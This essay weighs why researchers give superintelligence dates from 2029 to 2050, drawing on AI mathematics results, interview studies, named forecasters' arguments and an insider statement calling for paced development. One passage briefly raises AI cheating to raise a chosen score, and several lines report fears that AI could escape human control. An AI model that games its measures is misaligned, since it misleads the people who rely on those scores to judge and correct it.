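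He argues that current AI is best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that such problems make up more of AI research than of mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand ideas, and they value many conjectures mainly for the theories that come from working on them. AI companies want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model more capable, and they can use the method without understanding why it works. An AI that tried thousands of plausible changes and combined ideas from different fields would therefore be even more useful to them than to mathematicians.

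His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified its central mechanism. If other useful combinations of published ideas remain undiscovered, a persistent machine might find them quickly. But this is one example chosen with hindsight. In 2015 nobody knew which of many promising combinations would work, and a fair test would also count the ones that led nowhere.

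Patel quotes an objection from an essay by Toby Ord, who wrote that AI was starting to automate proof, but that there was "very little evidence" that it could ask powerful questions or find deep new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without this ability, so the ability may matter less than people assume. He also concedes that AI has been disproportionately good at tasks such as finding counterexamples, where one example can disprove a general claim.

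Patel also points to hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to reach. These results show that AI can solve a wide range of problems, but they don't address Ord's point. People had already posed these problems, so even solving all of them would not show that AI can ask good new questions.

The mathematician Daniel Litt expects that gap to close. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at "most or all aspects" of mathematics. This assumption is reasonable because it extends a trend that has continued for three years, but the trend is not evidence that AI can already do what Ord describes.

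After Patel's essay appeared, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as their example of progress that needs insight and whose timing nobody can predict. Evidently, either AI can help supply that kind of insight, or some problems that seemed to need it can be solved by a very large amount of systematic work. Either would support Patel's case, because forecasters have usually treated missing insights as the main reason human-level AI might take much longer than the trends suggest.

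How much Ord's objection matters for the dates depends on what AI research still needs. AI can pursue a clear goal, such as making training cheaper, without asking deep questions. If superintelligence requires only a long series of such improvements, the results in mathematics are a good sign that machines could find many of them. Those results are much weaker evidence if it requires a new way of learning that nobody has described.

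AI research also takes longer to check than mathematics. A computer can verify a finished proof without running an experiment, but researchers have to test a training method by training a model. The longest training runs take about 25 times as long as OpenAI's system spent on the whole Navier–Stokes problem, though researchers do most of their testing on much smaller models, which takes far less time. Even so, AI could become as good at AI research as it is at mathematics and still take considerably longer to produce a comparable series of results.

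## Why do informed researchers disagree about the dates?

Two researchers can accept every published measurement of AI progress and still predict dates decades apart. They may have different machines in mind, or disagree about whether today's methods can produce the machine. They may also disagree about how far to trust recent trends, and about whether an AI that is skilled at tasks with checkable results will also have good judgement. People inside the AI companies see evidence that outsiders can't, and everyone involved benefits if others believe them.

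### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nearly everyone accepted that AI could in principle improve itself. (Field and colleagues write in one place that all but one accepted this, and in another that two clearly dismissed it.)

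Seventeen researchers described a similar route, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about how hard this would be. Most company researchers saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which the professor called mostly a huge search through possible settings. One company researcher expected gradual change and criticised the idea that somebody would one day suddenly get self-improvement working.

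Sixteen of the 25 people raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and 20 ranked automated research among the most serious risks, so at least 11 did both. Concern about automated research is therefore a poor guide to whether someone expects explosive growth, let alone when they expect it.

The sample can't show how common these views are, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed with each other, but someone who dismisses the whole subject is unlikely to spend an hour discussing it. There were only seven company researchers and nine academics, so a few different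 volunteers could also have changed the split between the two groups.

### Which machine?

According to Mowshowitz, people who ask how much time is left may mean the time until an AI has some stated ability, until AI takes over AI research, until the physical world changes, or until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. A forecaster could expect these events to come years apart, yet a headline could make them look like one prediction.

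Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show how much the definitions differ. According to the French podcast *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, replied that even general intelligence was still out of reach, because AI can't do some practical and physical things that children learn naturally. The two could agree completely about the proof and still disagree about superintelligence, because Musk was impressed by one extraordinary achievement while LeCun was asking about the breadth of ordinary ability. By the usual definition, which covers virtually all intellectual work, Musk is wrong. But LeCun's examples don't count against an early date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could do its job without those abilities.

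Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, said in December 2026 that nobody would achieve human-level AI in 2027. He argued that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. His prediction and the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could both come true, though they seem to conflict, if the system was excellent at AI research and unreliable at most other work.

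Some researchers reject the question of when superintelligence will arrive. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. He complains that people moved from "AI" to "AGI" to "superintelligence" as each word stopped being enough. Someone who thinks the word has no useful meaning won't give a date for it, so a list of forecasts leaves out some of the strongest sceptics.

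The time between two milestones could show how much the choice of definition matters, something that debating definitions can't settle. Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher. If its successors surpass the best lawyers, biologists and generals within a few months, people who dismissed the first milestone as too narrow will have been wrong. Forecasters who expect the second milestone to follow the first quickly will have been wrong if it takes ten years, even if they predicted the first date correctly.

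### Is a new idea needed?

LeCun is the best-known researcher who thinks language models can't lead to human-level AI. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he argued in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most of the real world is not. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a job without training for it. He wants researchers to build "world models", systems that learn physical laws and cause and effect so they can predict the effects of their own actions.

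In late November, Yann LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). That could be true and still make little difference to the dates, because developers now also train their leading models on images and let them learn by trial and error. The point about the teenager is stronger, because current AI usually needs far more practice than a person does.

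Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, mostly agrees with LeCun about that weakness. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do the work of his video editor. He also points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year. He thinks machines will soon help to find whatever today's models lack. Sergiu Klainerman disagrees, writing that for the foreseeable future, people will still have to make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas.

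So the two sides could agree that an important idea is missing and still give very different dates. If machines can find it, its absence may delay progress by a few months. If only people can, nobody knows how long it will take, and a forecaster who extends today's trends may predict a date that is far too early.

The best evidence would be AI learning unfamiliar things much faster. Patel suggests timing how long it takes to master a video game it has never seen. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher, told Patel he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If systems built with present methods can do such things after a few hours of practice, LeCun should think human-level AI is much nearer. If they keep improving at code and mathematics but still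 need enormous amounts of practice for each new game or chore, Patel should move his date later. If a world model is the first to learn new tasks within hours, LeCun would be right about the method, but human-level AI could still arrive early.

### From checkable work to judgement

Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said that AI can produce as many ideas as anyone wants, so the hard part is recognising the good ones. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick those few. This may be especially hard for models because they tend to learn what is typical in their data.

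A reader named Cindy Wu made a similar objection to Patel's forecast. AI improves quickly when it has a score to raise, but somebody first has to choose a score that the AI can't raise by cheating. Wu thinks turning vague aims into measurable ones is most of the work of building human-level AI.

Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Another would be whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that methods designed for narrow tests have proved useful far more widely. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

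His other evidence is a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and artificially generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This is useful evidence that AI could automate the work. But the study used public data for the first stage of training, and Wu's objection applies most strongly to the later stages, where developers must decide what counts as a good answer.

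Mathematicians have the same dispute about their own field. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted in July 2026 that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct but calls this prediction irresponsible. He points out that Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree and above, but mathematicians have essentially forgotten his original proof. Évariste Galois then explained which equations can be solved, by studying the symmetries of their solutions, and this changed the whole of algebra. Klainerman argues that settling old questions does not show that a machine can do what Galois did.

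Tsimerman's prediction can be tested. If mathematicians start using a concept that an AI introduced without being asked, and it helps them solve other problems, Klainerman will have lost his best argument. If several more years of AI proofs produce no such concept, Tsimerman should be less confident. One of Field's participants, who worked at a large technology company, suggested a more direct test for AI research, in which models would judge research ideas in a field whose papers they had not trained on. If the models' scores kept rising, the participant would start to think an intelligence explosion was getting closer. If scores kept rising on coding tests but stayed flat on this one, people who extrapolate from coding should expect a longer wait for one.

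### Recent trends or older history?

On an Epoch AI podcast about the world in 2040, one speaker imagined that economists would call a forecast of 10% annual economic growth by 2035 insanely high, while AI researchers would call it insanely low. Economists are used to US output per person growing by about 2% a year, whereas AI researchers are used to test results that improve dramatically within months.

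The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had also learned from different histories. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories remember that the arguments made two and four years earlier for why progress would stall "just turned out to be false". Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI. LeCun said in Seoul that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take control (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

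One company researcher told Field about a forecast that assumed a recent trend would continue, with METR's time horizon doubling every four months. The researcher guessed that a horizon of 40 hours was about five doublings away. That implied a horizon of about an hour and a quarter at the time, reaching 40 hours around the spring of 2027. On that schedule, the horizon would have been about three and a half hours in early 2026. Even the low end of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was higher than that, so the forecast date was, if anything, too late.

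Erdil, who is more sceptical of an explosion, has admitted to a similar error. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he said that some of his predictions from November 2023 had been too conservative, especially about mathematics. The speaker who discussed growth in 2035 would not have been very surprised to see AI solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and AI did so in November 2026.

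People who rely on older history have been right about the economy so far, since productivity growth is still close to its usual rate. History has been the better guide to what happens when people put a technology to use, though recent trends have predicted test scores better. The dates for superintelligence depend heavily on AI research, which resembles both test-taking and practical use. Much of it is like a coding test, but it also needs expensive equipment, slow experiments and people who agree on what to try.

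Economic growth could still force either side to change its mind about a singularity. If US output per person grew by 5% or more a year for several years, and this wasn't a recovery from a recession, economists could no longer treat 2% as a safe guide. If companies had AI that could do almost all office work and growth was still about 2% five years later, people who expect superintelligence to transform the world at once should allow much more time for that transformation.

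### How the same data can give 2029 and 2050

Erdil and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself without more computing power or much new real-world data. In their conversation with Patel in November 2026, Erdil said the evidence was too weak to be confident that it can, so he gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within about three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI will probably finish automating AI research in 2027 and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

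This disagreement alone can move a date by more than ten years. Suppose two people agree that an explosion by the end of 2029 would bring superintelligence by then, and that without one, progress would be slower, with a 5% chance of superintelligence arriving in each later year if it hadn't already. They differ only in the chance they give the explosion. With a 15% chance, the probability that superintelligence has still not arrived n years after 2029 is 0.85 × 0.95^n, which falls to one half when n is about 10.3.

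| Chance of an explosion by the end of 2029 | Even-chance date for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 55% | Before the end of 2029 |
| 45% | Late 2031 |
| 30% | Mid-2036 |
| 15% | 2040 |

The 5% figure is invented, and neither man made this calculation. But the last date happens to match the year by which Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance.

Full automation is also a different milestone from superintelligence. Suppose the more sceptical person is predicting when machines will be able to do every job, including physical ones, and expects the necessary robots and factories to arrive ten years after machines can do the thinking. That person's date then moves from 2040 to 2050. The two people are now more than twenty years apart, although they have seen the same test results and disagree only about one probability and one definition. Comparing only their even-chance dates also makes the disagreement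 look larger than it is. Someone whose date is 2050 may still think there is a 15% chance of superintelligence before 2030, which is enough to worry about.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years, or until around 2055. He now gives 2040 for full automation. His forecast moved by about 15 years in less than two years, so a forecaster's current date may be a poor guide to what the same person will think after the next few models.

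A chip shortage could test the main disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo if it stopped a leading company's computing power for research from growing for a year while the company's AI researchers kept getting better. If progress still sped up, Erdil should move towards Kokotajlo's date, and if it slowed down, Kokotajlo should move towards Erdil's.

### Who gains from which date?

Some of the more sceptical researchers told Field and colleagues that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Academics have reasons to be cautious. One participant said that a researcher who raises these ideas at a university may look like "a bit of a crackpot", and another suggested that academics feared losing their funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough.

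Sceptics also attribute the warnings about superintelligence to motives, but they disagree about which ones. Jordan told Cerf that the companies are seeking attention, and that once they are listed on the stock market, saving humanity will be a convenient excuse for missing their targets. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many members who worry about AI, and says its followers in the laboratories suffer from paranoia. If LeCun is right that the warnings are bad for business, Jordan's explanation is less convincing.

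LeCun chairs AMI Labs, a startup that builds world models and stands to gain if investors share his view that language models are a dead end. He explains that view in Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

People can have a motive to make a claim whether or not it is true, so these claims still have to be judged on the evidence. Employers are also not a reliable guide to people's dates. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and gives 2040, while Patel, a podcaster, gives 2030. Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, has even shorter timelines. He writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that enormous changes may well come within months rather than years.

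### What insiders fear

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The list of signatures is good evidence against what Jordan told Cerf, that the fear comes largely from naive young employees, many of whom aren't really engineers.

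The statement is much weaker evidence about dates. It contains no year, probability or definition of superintelligence. Its signatories write that the companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance would have good reason to sign. We also can't tell from the number of signatures what share of employees agree, since nobody recorded the views of those who didn't sign.

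The signatories' personal comments show how much their expectations differ. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the companies are very close to building AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google, wrote only that if AI is going to be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Narayanan uses electricity as his example of a technology that took decades to change the economy.

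Insiders can see unreleased models and internal research results that others can't. That is a reason to take their dates seriously, though several of Field's participants pointed out that firm believers are more likely to join these companies. Agreement inside a company may therefore partly reflect whom it hired. The gap between what insiders and outsiders can see may also grow. Of the 20 participants who clearly said what companies would do with AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected them to keep it for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

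An AI company could test how much of the disagreement comes from private evidence by having a group of academic sceptics write down their dates, showing them its unreleased models and internal results in confidence, and then asking them again. If most of them then gave much earlier dates, outsiders would have good reason to trust the insiders more. If their dates hardly changed, the insiders should ask whether their own short timelines come from the evidence or from the people around them.
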